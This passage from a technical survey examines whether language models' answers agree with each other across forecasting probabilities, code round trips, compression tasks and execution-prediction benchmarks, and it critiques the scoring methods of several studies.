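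The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were slightly incoherent, and making Mistral's coherent typically required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models' rankings on coherence and accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Their Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. One reason is that an error of 0.1 in a well-calibrated probability adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. The stock prices may also have been in some models' training data, which could have affected their accuracy.

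Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to look for the causes of incoherence. Randomness was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. When they asked about all 14 events in one request, the incoherence almost disappeared, so the model could produce a coherent set of answers but did not do so when asked each question separately. Irrelevant remarks made it less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect.

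Agents that research a question before answering may do better. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* covers nine agents, built on 2026 models, that spend several minutes reading web pages for every forecast. They rarely fail simple logical checks, so FutureSearch uses a broader test. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are logically compatible, but they imply that if Russia invades at least one of these countries, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

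FutureSearch has a model find and repair such oddities, and measures inconsistency by how much the repairs change the forecasts. On 1,430 questions, the average change ranged from 0.96 percentage points for an agent built on Claude Opus 5 to 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5. Of the nine agents, the Opus agent was also the most accurate and the Sonnet agent the least. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all nine was 0.85.

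This is weaker evidence for logical consistency than it may seem. The reviewing model has to judge what is plausible, which takes forecasting skill. An agent whose forecasts resemble the reviewer's will need few repairs, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with a good forecaster. The reviewer's skill may also partly explain why the repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them significantly. ArbitrageForecaster did not have this problem because it applied only the laws of probability.

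Training can also combine consistency with other information. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty for arbitrage. This training removed the incoherence and made the models more accurate on facts than a control model. But it also included the correct probabilities for statements and their negations, and training on those probabilities without the penalty produced part of the improvement on negation.

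In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model for good forecasts but not for consistency. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. They then tested it on questions that Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028. Its average arbitrage score, which is lower when forecasts are more consistent, fell by 15%. The score fell by 75% on the "and" rule and 67% on the consequence rule, but rose by 46% on negation. A model can therefore become a better forecaster while becoming less consistent in the probabilities it gives to an event happening and not happening.

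## Does a program's meaning survive a round trip through a model?

Code suits consistency tests because a computer can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, whereas deciding whether two English sentences mean the same thing takes judgement. Any difference in the outputs shows that the programs behave differently, but programs whose outputs all match may still differ on untested inputs.

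Researchers test models on round trips, in which a model transforms something and then reverses the transformation. For example, a model can describe a program in English and then write a new program from its own description. The new program should behave like the old one.

### A chain of programs and descriptions

Min, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Self-Consistency of Code Large Language Models with IdentityChain*, repeat this round trip several times:

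1. The model receives a specification, which is a description of what a program should do, and writes a program.
2. The model describes its program without seeing the specification.
3. The model writes a new program from its own description.
4. Software runs the old and new programs on the same test inputs and compares their outputs.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the newest program, for five rounds in all.

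Min and colleagues call a model self-consistent on a specification if every program and description after the specification has the same meaning. (This has nothing to do with self-consistency decoding.) If p₀ is the first program, d₁ its description and p₁ the program written from d₁, the rule for every round i is:

meaning(pᵢ) = meaning(dᵢ₊₁) = meaning(pᵢ₊₁)

Strong self-consistency also requires the first program to match the original specification. A model that makes a mistake in the first program and then preserves it is self-consistent, but not strongly so.

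Software cannot compare the meaning of a description with that of a program, so IdentityChain compares only the programs. The test output match score for two programs is:

matching outputs ÷ number of test cases

Wrong outputs count as a match if they are identical, and error messages must match in full. A model passes a problem only if all outputs match in every round.

Suppose a model is given the specification "return the first even number in a list, or −1 if there is none" and writes a correct program. It then describes that program as "returns the first even number in a list". When it writes a new program from this description, the program has no instruction for a list without even numbers, so in Python it returns "None".

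| Test input | Original program | New program | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 | 8 | 8 | yes |
| 2, 6 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 3 | −1 | None | no |

The test output match score is 2/3. Each step looks correct on its own, since the original program meets the specification, the description is true, and the new program does what the description asks. But the −1 has disappeared. Min and colleagues found real omissions of this kind, in which models described what happens if a condition holds but not what happens otherwise. In another case, a program checked that its inputs were integers, but the model's description mentioned only "numbers".

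The two programs would have matched without the third test. IdentityChain uses two sets of Python exercises: HumanEvalPlus, with about 16 tests per problem, and MBPP, with about three. Every model was more self-consistent on MBPP, perhaps partly because fewer tests are less likely to detect a change in a program's meaning.

### Accuracy and self-consistency

Min and colleagues describe their study as covering eleven models, although they give results for 13. All of them date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's best models. These are some of the scores on the 163 HumanEvalPlus problems:

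| Model | Accuracy of first program | Self-consistent for one round | Self-consistent for five rounds | Strongly self-consistent for five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.0% | 81.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 84.0% | 76.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 56.4% | 50.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 54.6% | 44.2% | 27.6% | 20.2% |
| Code Llama 13B | 35.6% | 17.8% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
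| Code Llama 7B | 23.9% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than GPT-4 but less self-consistent, and the larger Code Llama was more accurate but less self-consistent than the smaller one. Both patterns also appear on MBPP. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar accuracy, but GPT-4 was much more self-consistent. Min and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is distinct from accuracy.

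StarCoderBase-7B is a weak example of a less accurate model being more self-consistent. On HumanEvalPlus, it beat the slightly more accurate 15B version on strong self-consistency by only 8.6% to 8.0%, a difference of one problem, and it did worse on ordinary self-consistency (16.0% to 17.2% over five rounds). Accuracy and self-consistency can rank two similar models differently, but across all 13 models, accuracy and five-round self-consistency on HumanEvalPlus have a correlation of about 0.92.

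GPT-4's scores suggest one reason for this. The model preserved the behaviour of 85% of its correct programs through five rounds (104 of 122), but only 49% of its incorrect ones (20 of 41). Problems that are hard to solve may also be hard to describe, and a faulty program may do something odd that a short description misses.

The chains drift less in later rounds, and most failures happen in the first three. GPT-4 preserves 76% of programs through all five rounds, but it would preserve only 42% if it had an independent 16% chance of failing in each round. Min and colleagues use greedy decoding, so once a model reproduces a program or description word for word, it repeats itself from then on.

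Matching outputs are only a rough sign that the description was right. When people judged whether GPT-3.5's descriptions matched its programs, their verdicts correlated at 0.46 with the test output match score, compared with 0.29 for checking only whether both programs passed or both failed. Part of the mismatch arises because the judges rejected any description containing a wrong example, even if the rest was correct.

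A useless model can get a perfect self-consistency score. For example, a model that responded to every specification with a program that adds two numbers, and always described that program correctly, would write the same program in every round. It would almost always fail strong self-consistency, which also requires the first program to match the specification.

### Starting from working code

Another way to rule out such a model is to start with code that already works. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) ask a model to describe a short passage of code in at most 128 characters. Software then replaces the passage with the description, and the model writes code to fill the gap. Round-trip correctness is the share of attempts in which the resulting code passes all its tests. The model writes three descriptions of each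 passage and one new version from each description, so if only one version passes, the score is 1/3.

The surrounding code sometimes makes the missing passage obvious. To measure how much the description helps, Allamanis and colleagues replace it with an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement", and subtract the resulting score from the original one. They call the difference the forward lift. On HumanEval, the exercises from which HumanEvalPlus derives, Gemini Nano 2 scored 18.9% with its descriptions and 15.2% without them, so most of its round-trip score came from guessing the missing code. Most of DeepSeek-Coder-33B's score depended on its descriptions, since it fell from 40.2% to 9.8% without them.

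Round-trip correctness correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.96 across seven models, on both HumanEval and a set of data science problems. But the scores for two Gemini models varied widely across 58 open-source projects, so results on standard exercises may not apply to other kinds of code.

A model could score well just by copying the code into its description and then copying it back. The 128-character limit on descriptions prevents this only for longer passages, since the passages from open-source projects ranged from 32 to 384 characters. Allamanis and colleagues think copying is unlikely unless someone trains a model to maximise the score.

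The limit also creates the opposite problem, because a short description has to leave something out. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) allowed longer descriptions and tested whole files. Gemini 3.5 Flash described eleven files from a Python mathematics library, then rewrote each from its description. On average, the new files passed 32% of the original tests. Some descriptions omitted exact text that the tests checked for, and others omitted a component the file had to import. One faulty import could stop a file from running, which gave it a score of zero.

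Arman and Molybog then used another model to improve the instructions for writing descriptions. The new instructions, which asked for every import, exact value and error condition, raised the average score from 50% to 100% on two files that had not been used to develop them. Two files is a very small sample, but the result shows that a round trip can fail because the description leaves out details that the same model includes when asked.

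### Training on descriptions of code

Models can also learn from their own descriptions. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *InverseCoder* that models were better at describing code than writing it. A model based on Code Llama solved 62.4% of MBPP problems. When it described correct solutions, GPT-4 turned 74.3% of the descriptions back into working code. This comparison favours describing, because the researchers left out problems for which GPT-4 produced no runnable code.

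Wu and colleagues had the model write ten possible instructions for each of about 90,000 pieces of code and choose the one that seemed to fit best. They then trained a new model to write the code from the chosen instructions, followed by further training on the original data. To measure the effect, they asked each model to write a program, describe it, and write a new one from the description. The table shows how often the two programs behaved alike on the MBPP tests:

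| Base model | Without the new data | With the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 76.1% | 80.4% |

Accuracy on MBPP rose by only about one percentage point in each case, so better accuracy probably does not explain the whole improvement. The training taught the models to write code from descriptions like those a model produces, which is what the last step of the test requires. They may have become better at reading such descriptions without becoming better at describing programs.

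### Compressing and decompressing text

A description in English can be incomplete or ambiguous, but lossless compression preserves every character. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) uses lossless compression in a stricter benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval. The benchmark contains 250 inputs, including repeated letters, server logs, configuration files and small tables. The simplest of its four compression methods is run-length encoding, which replaces a run of identical characters with the character and a count, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2".

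The model must work out each answer without running any code. Two of the four tasks show it a program that does what the question asks, and the other two show it the program for the opposite direction:

| Task | Text given | Program shown | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | aaabbbcc | compressor | a3b3c2 |
| Compress by inversion | aaabbbcc | decompressor | a3b3c2 |
| Decompress | a3b3c2 | decompressor | aaabbbcc |
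| Decompress by inversion | a3b3c2 | compressor | aaabbbcc |

The other methods are harder to carry out by hand. LZW builds a dictionary of strings that have already appeared and replaces them with numbers. Arithmetic coding turns the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. Huffman coding gives common characters shorter binary codes than rare ones.

Maveli and colleagues give full results for 15 open models with between 1 billion and 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Models with fewer than 4 billion scored close to zero on most tasks. The best was QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The table shows how often at least one of its five attempts was exactly right, before and after fine-tuning:

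| Method | Compress | Compress by inversion | Decompress | Decompress by inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% → 80.0% | 66.8% → 86.0% | 53.2% → 76.5% | 61.2% → 86.0% |
| LZW | 18.0% → 87.5% | 18.7% → 87.5% | 12.6% → 62.5% | 15.4% → 62.5% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% → 78.6% | 41.6% → 84.6% | 2.3% → 30.8% | 2.9% → 23.1% |
| Huffman | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 7.9% → 35.0% | 11.1% → 50.0% |

For the fine-tuning, Maveli and colleagues recorded each step of the compression programs as they ran, and had another model turn these records into written reasoning. This produced fewer than 100 training examples for each method. They call the improvement modest, but accuracy on LZW compression rose from 18.0% to 87.5%. The figures after fine-tuning may come from very small samples, since one of them, 30.77%, matches 4 correct answers out of 13. The training examples excluded inputs that took many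 steps to process. If the test questions did too, they were easier than the full benchmark.

Maveli and colleagues also had QwQ-32B criticise and revise its own answers on arithmetic coding. The first round helped, especially on the inversion tasks, but the second added little. Revision stopped once an answer was correct, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one, which may have exaggerated the gain. But the settings limited each reply to about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 16,000 in the main test, and a reasoning model might have done better with more room to check its work.

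### Does a failed round trip show incoherence?

Maveli and colleagues conclude that models often pass the separate tasks but fail the combined round trip, and they attribute this to "mutually inconsistent internal representations". Their published scores do not establish this, because each score covers only one of the four tasks. Given QwQ-32B's separate scores on run-length compression and decompression, it could pass both on anywhere from 11% to 53% of inputs. The figure would be 31% if its successes on the two tasks were independent.

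Correct answers are always consistent, so a model that compresses and decompresses a text correctly cannot fail the round trip. But the benchmark can penalise a consistent model. If a model always wrote the count before the letter, and read it the same way, it would turn "aaabbbcc" into "3a3b2c" and back without losing anything, but the first answer would count as wrong.

Simple slips can explain many of the failures. A model that gets each character right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will write a perfect 100-character answer only 37% of the time and a perfect 300-character answer only 5% of the time. QwQ-32B's single attempts at run-length compression were exactly right 32% of the time but averaged about 80% similarity to the correct answer. Seventeen of 19 models solved the short string "CCCGGGCCCGGG", but there were long strings of DNA letters that none of them solved. The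 same rule applies to short and long strings, so the models that solved the short one probably understood the rule.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) supports this explanation. It attributes failures on long but simple tasks to mistakes in carrying out the steps rather than an inability to reason. Models also made more mistakes when their earlier errors were in the prompt, although reasoning before answering reduced this effect. The prompts in RoundTripCodeEval tell models not to include reasoning, so most of the models had to produce long answers without writing out the intermediate steps.

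The arithmetic coding test also has a problem, because the benchmark's program stores the compressed text as an ordinary floating-point number, which holds about 16 decimal digits. That is enough for roughly a dozen characters of varied text, so even a flawless decompressor could not recover most longer inputs. Compression is much easier to pass because the scoring accepts any number within 0.001 of the right one, and encoding the first few characters is usually enough to get that close. QwQ-32B's scores of 27.6% for compressing and 2.3% for decompressing may therefore reflect the test's design more than a gap in the model's understanding.

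The Huffman compression scores are also suspicious. Almost no model got any Huffman compression right, even though several could decompress, and one of the inputs is "UUUUUUUU", which compresses to a single zero and a table with one entry. A mismatch in the answer format may partly explain the low scores.

Larger and newer models may do better. Maveli and colleagues list several models of about 70 billion parameters among those they evaluated, but omit them from their main results. They list none of the most capable commercial models. *TREAT* (2025) reports that larger and more recent models score higher on the related task of predicting the inputs and outputs of Python and Java programs, with Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 87.8%.

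*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests this more directly by giving 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. After ten such round trips, 17 of the 19 models had preserved Python files almost perfectly, scoring at least 98%. Across all 52 kinds of document, however, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost about 25% of the content on average.

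A model could preserve a document by not making the edits at all, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models were attempting them. Most of the damage came from a few large failures rather than a steady loss. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in 62% of its runs. The models introduced new errors even when they repeated edits. This fits occasional slips better than incompatible ideas of an edit and its reverse, which should make a model fail whenever that pair comes up. Some edits may also be consistently too hard for the models.

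## Do a model's predictions about one program agree with each other?

Execution prediction means saying what a program will do on an input without running it. A round trip tests whether a model can preserve a program's behaviour, while execution prediction tests whether it can work that behaviour out. It is a good source of linked questions, because a single run of the program settles the answers to all of them. Suppose x is 7 when this program starts:

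```
1  if x > 3:
2      x = x - 8
3  if x > 0:
4      x = x * 10
5  print(x)
```

A tester can ask four linked questions about it:

1. Does line 2 run?
2. What is x when the program reaches line 3?
3. Which line runs straight after line 3?
4. What does the program print?

Since 7 is greater than 3, line 2 runs and sets x to −1. The test on line 3 then fails, so the program skips line 4 and prints −1. A model's predictions contradict each other if it gives −1 as the value of x at line 3 but also predicts that line 4 runs.

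### REval's consistency score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, built a benchmark called REval from questions of these four kinds. It has 3,152 problems based on two sets of Python exercises. The researchers assume that each question requires the knowledge needed for the one before it, so a model should not get a later question right after getting an earlier one wrong. Their incremental consistency score gives each set of four answers:

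- 1 if all four are right
- 1/2 if only the first three are right
- 1/4 if only the first two are right
- 1/8 if only the first is right
- 0 for any other pattern

The average over all problems, multiplied by 100, is the model's score. Here is how it would rate some possible answers about the five-line program:

| Mistake | Line 2 runs? | x at line 3 | Line after 3 | Output | Score | Do the answers fit together? |
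|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | −1 | 5 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| Thinks line 2 is skipped | no | 7 | 4 | 70 | 0 | yes |
| Misjudges the test on line 3 | yes | −1 | 4 | −10 | 1/4 | no |
| Right output, wrong path | yes | −1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | no |

The second row starts with a mistake, but the later answers follow correctly from it. The row scores zero, even though four wrong answers do not break the assumed order. The third row contains a contradiction but scores a quarter of a point. The score therefore measures a mixture of accuracy and consistency.

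The 15 models, all from 2023 or early 2024, averaged 10.3 out of 100. GPT-4-Turbo did best with 42.5, followed by GPT-3.5 with 20.6. No open model reached 20.

The assumed order of difficulty was also wrong, because the output was much easier to predict than the next line to run. On average, the models correctly predicted whether a line runs 61.0% of the time, a variable's value 35.6% of the time, the next line 19.4% of the time and the output 61.8% of the time.

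One of REval's problems suggests why. A function finds the largest prime factor of 15 by trying each number from 2 to 15 in a loop. GPT-3.5 and the 34B version of Code Llama both predicted that the function would return as soon as it had updated the largest factor found so far, but the loop actually continues. A model that makes this mistake can still get the output right, because the function's description gives its purpose and the largest prime factor of 15 is obviously 5. A model can therefore predict the right output and the wrong execution path because it uses two sources of information, rather than because it holds two incompatible beliefs about the program.

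GPT-4-Turbo predicted 82.6% of outputs correctly but only 57.7% of next lines, so in roughly a quarter of problems it must have got the output right and the next line wrong, which scores zero. Given its accuracies, it could not have scored more than about 62, however consistent it was.

Independent errors would already give GPT-4-Turbo a score of about 35. Its accuracies on the four questions were 88.4%, 71.4%, 57.7% and 82.6%, so the sum is:

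| Right answers | Probability | Weight | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.884 × 0.714 × 0.577 × 0.826 = 0.301 | 1 | 30.1 |
| First three | 0.884 × 0.714 × 0.577 × 0.174 = 0.063 | 1/2 | 3.2 |
| First two | 0.884 × 0.714 × 0.423 × 0.174 = 0.046 | 1/4 | 1.2 |
| First only | 0.884 × 0.286 × 0.423 × 0.174 = 0.019 | 1/8 | 0.2 |

This is an approximation, because the published output accuracy counts each pair of program and input once, while the consistency score counts each pair once for every line the benchmark asks about. GPT-4-Turbo's actual consistency score, 42.5, is somewhat higher, which could mean that it connects the questions or just that some programs are easier than others.

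The same sum gives a baseline of about 15 for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for the 7B version of Code Llama trained to follow instructions. That Code Llama model also scored 4.1, so its answers to the four questions agreed no more than chance would predict. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its score rose to 7.5, but the baseline also rose to about 6.5, so most of the improvement came from better accuracy.

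Chen, Li and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8, which may have made the models look less consistent.

### Right outputs from wrong reasoning

Another way to test consistency is to check whether the steps of a whole simulation fit together, even if the values are wrong. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, introduces a task called CES that does this. In CES, a simulation is coherent if it obeys the ordinary logic of execution. The mistaken belief that line 2 is skipped would therefore produce a coherent simulation with the wrong output. If a model gets the right output from an incoherent simulation, the answer is classed as suspiciously correct, because it may come from a shortcut or from memory.

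Across 16 models, 81.4% of simulations on HumanEval programs were coherent. Of these, 46.9% led to the right output. The other 53.1% led to a wrong output because they contained a mistake that the model carried through to the end. REval would have scored most of these at or near zero.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most incoherent models, mainly because they took shortcuts based on natural language in the code, such as names and descriptions. These shortcuts are a weakness if a name is misleading, but experienced programmers take them too, for example when they skip the details of a function that obviously sorts a list. An incoherent simulation is stronger evidence of a problem if the model presents it as the reason for its answer.

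Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested models on 479 questions from LiveCodeBench, which is based on people's solutions to programming contests. Three experts labelled the reasoning behind each correct prediction without knowing which model had written it. They judged the reasoning flawed in 55% of cases for Llama 3.2, 50% for Mistral and 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder, but only 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

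The true figures may be higher, because two of the published examples of sound reasoning contain mistakes. In one, Llama 3.2 counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. It lists only six (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8) but gives the correct total of seven. In the other, IBM's GraniteCode gives the first letters of "an" and "apple" as "an", when they are "aa". Both models were responding after the researchers had told them that their earlier answers were wrong. GraniteCode's question had only two possible answers, so this feedback revealed the right one.

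### The same program with different inputs

A model that understands a program should be able to predict what it does on more than one input. CES compares tests that take the same path through a program with tests that take different ones. In the five-line program, starting values of 7 and 6 take the same path, while 12 takes a different one, through line 4. If a model predicts the output correctly for 7 but not for 6, a difficult branch cannot explain the error.

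CES rates each model's consistency across tests as strong, weak or random. Consistency was random in 48.9% of cases, weak in 45.4% and strong in only about 6%. Low accuracy explains at least part of this inconsistency, since a model that gets about half its predictions right will produce mixed results across tests even if it treats every path alike.

More accurate models provide a better test. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) took 684 of the 800 short, AI-written Python functions in the CRUXEval benchmark and automatically generated ten changed inputs for each. Their strict robustness score is the share of programs for which a model predicts every output correctly. The last column of the table shows the score expected if errors were independent, which is the accuracy on changed inputs raised to the tenth power.

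| Model | Original inputs right | Changed inputs right | All changed inputs right | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.7% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 10% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.9% | 41.8% | 16.8% | under 0.1% |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.2% | 43.3% | 4.4% | under 0.1% |

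GPT-5.2's errors were strongly clustered by program. It made no mistakes on 56% of the programs and got only about 54% of the changed inputs right on the rest, so it seems to have a reliable grasp of some programs but not others. The strict score also depends on how errors are distributed across programs. The two 7B models got similar shares of changed inputs right, but Nemotron made errors on many more programs, so it rarely got all ten inputs right for a program.

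A model whose errors are bunched in certain programs may not understand the programs it gets right. Some functions return the same value for almost any input, so it is easy to predict ten of their outputs correctly.

### Why did GPT-5.2 do worse on changed inputs?

Spiess and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 is brittle, but their settings may explain part of the result. They used each commercial model's default configuration, as many developers do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's default reasoning effort is "none", and users have to raise it if they want the model to think before answering. The prompt also told models to output only the answer. GPT-5.2 was therefore probably predicting outputs without working through the code.

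This could explain why GPT-5 Nano, a small, older model, did so much better on changed inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that Nano may be a compressed version of a larger model, and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. They did not run GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on to test either explanation.

A lack of reasoning does not explain why GPT-5.2 did so well on the *original* inputs, but another experiment provides a clue. When the prompt included instructions to pay attention to data types and possible errors, the model's accuracy fell to 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the changed ones. The gap disappeared because the model lost its advantage on the original inputs. About four percentage points of its errors came from wrongly predicting that a program would crash, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

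Changing the code had a similar effect. GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% on the original inputs when the researchers renamed the variables, and 76.4% when they restructured the code. It scored close to 99% only when the code, input and prompt were all as published, and between 75% and 80% after any change. We would expect this if the model had learned answers to the published questions during training, which is possible because CRUXEval has been public since 2024. If so, 76–80% would be a better estimate of its ability to predict outputs without reasoning.

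Some inputs make a program crash. When the researchers asked for the output value on these inputs without mentioning errors, GPT-5.2 named the right type of error 14.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 48.6% and GPT-5 Nano 72.0%. When they told the models to report errors and gave an example, the figures rose to 80.6%, 98.2% and 88.5%. So most of GPT-5.2's and Gemini's failures with the original prompt came from following the instructions too literally.

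### The same program written differently

A programmer can rewrite code without changing what it does, so a model's prediction should stay the same. This is the equivalent of paraphrase consistency for code. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used five kinds of rewrite. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench programs for which three of their nine models predicted the right output:

| Rewrite | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder |
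|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 100.0% | 62.6% |
| Rename variables | 98.5% | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Turn comparisons around (x > 3 becomes 3 < x) | 81.0% | 76.0% | 58.5% |
| Swap the "if" and "else" parts | 78.3% | 71.4% | 50.7% |
| Replace one kind of loop with another | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.1% |
| Move the last steps of a loop outside it | 29.0% | 29.6% | 18.4% |

The researchers conclude that even the best models lack a stable understanding of code. However, the way they counted may explain the size of some drops. Many programs have no "else" or no suitable loop, so some rewrites cannot apply to them. If the percentages are out of all the programs in the benchmark, every program without a rewritten version counts as a failure.

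The last row fits this explanation well. All nine models, strong and weak, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score when the software moved the last steps of a loop outside it. That is roughly what would happen if only about 30% of programs had a loop that the software could rewrite this way, and the models did as well on those as before.

The counting method may also explain why renaming variables appears to help Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers made up to two versions of each program, and a program seems to count as a success if the model gets either version right, which makes success more likely when there are two.

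Neither problem explains Gemini 3's fall to 68.1% after renaming, since GPT-5.2's score shows that almost every program had a renamed version. But Spiess and colleagues found that renaming lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on CRUXEval only from 99.2% to 98.4%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska measured just 76.8% for Gemini 3 on the original CRUXEval questions, so something in their setup may have lowered its score even without a rewrite. They allowed five minutes per question and asked for explanations of at most 1,000 tokens.

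In tests by Spiess and colleagues, restructuring the code had a larger effect than renaming. They swapped operands, blocks and loop types and added code that never runs. These changes lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score to 95.8% and GPT-5 Nano's from 97.2% to 87.9%. The drops show inconsistency, but they are much smaller than the 70-point falls in the other experiment.

### Misleading comments

Programmers often add comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. The example program would still print −1 if a comment after line 5 said that it prints 70. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such text changes models' predictions, using 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench and 17 models from 2024 and early 2025.

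When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, general comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points. False messages printed by the program lowered it by 13.3 points, and specific but wrong hints about the result lowered it by 11.1 points. Renaming functions and variables lowered it by 4.6 points, and rewriting conditions in a more complicated form lowered it by only 1.6.

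Renaming lowered scores much more on LiveCodeBench (8.2 points) than on CRUXEval (2.4). LiveCodeBench functions have meaningful names, while CRUXEval functions are all called "f", so renaming removed less information from CRUXEval. This supports the view that models predict outputs partly from what a function is supposed to do.

Written reasoning helped, especially with wrong hints. Without it, wrong hints reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 19.7% of its original value, compared with 6.2% when the models reasoned step by step. Telling models to ignore the comments made little difference without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 39.7% to 41.8%, compared with 67.8% on the code without comments. With written reasoning, the same instruction raised its score from 70.2% to 82.1%.

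More reasoning did not always help. On LiveCodeBench, wrong hints lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 19.6 points on its low reasoning setting and 28.4 points on its high one. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.6 points and QwQ-32B lost 1.0, but in four cases QwQ-32B wrote over 32,000 tokens as it went back and forth between its own calculation and the hint. In one of these, it found the right output early but ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

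### Final outputs and intermediate values

Predictions of a program's final output are most clearly linked to predictions of the values from which the program calculates it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of prediction on 400 cases, most of them from programming contests. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the final output of a short run and a longer run, on different inputs. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the longer run, once in the middle of a loop and once just after it ends.

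One program reads a string of zeros and ones and adds to a running total called "ans" at every character. The short input has five characters and the long one has 1,002. The program prints 251502 for the long input. The question about values after the loop asks for "ans", which is also 251502, and for two other variables, which both equal 2.

The table shows the share of correct answers for three models, with reasoning on or off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest setting OpenAI offers.

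| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | on | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | on | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | on | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
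| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning made a far larger difference than the choice of model. This adds to the doubts about GPT-5.2's result on changed inputs.

A correct prediction about a short run of a program is weak evidence that a model understands the program. In 528 of 2,397 comparisons on Python programs, the prediction was right for the short run but wrong for the longer one, and the reverse was true in 147. With reasoning on, the counts were 339 and 26. The code was identical in each pair, but the longer run's input could also lead to different branches, larger numbers and longer answers, so the length of the run may not be the only cause.

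Spiess and colleagues found a similar pattern on shorter programs. The 14 models they tested averaged 58.5% accuracy when a run involved at most one decision, such as an "if" test or a step of a loop, but 33.7% when it involved more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, however, did not fall.

Models do not necessarily follow every step of a long run. In the 1,002-character example, the string alternates between 0 and 1, so a model could use a formula for the total. Chen, Bucur and colleagues point out that models may simulate the steps, derive a formula or recognise a familiar algorithm, and that accuracy alone cannot show which method a model used. After adjusting for question type and model, they found no clear evidence that longer runs or more data independently made errors more likely.

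A formula could also explain why models predict the final output more accurately than the values it is computed from. GPT-5.6 Sol got 77.0% of the long outputs right but 63.5% of the values after the loop. It therefore predicted the right output and at least one wrong value in at least 13.5% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in at least 31%.

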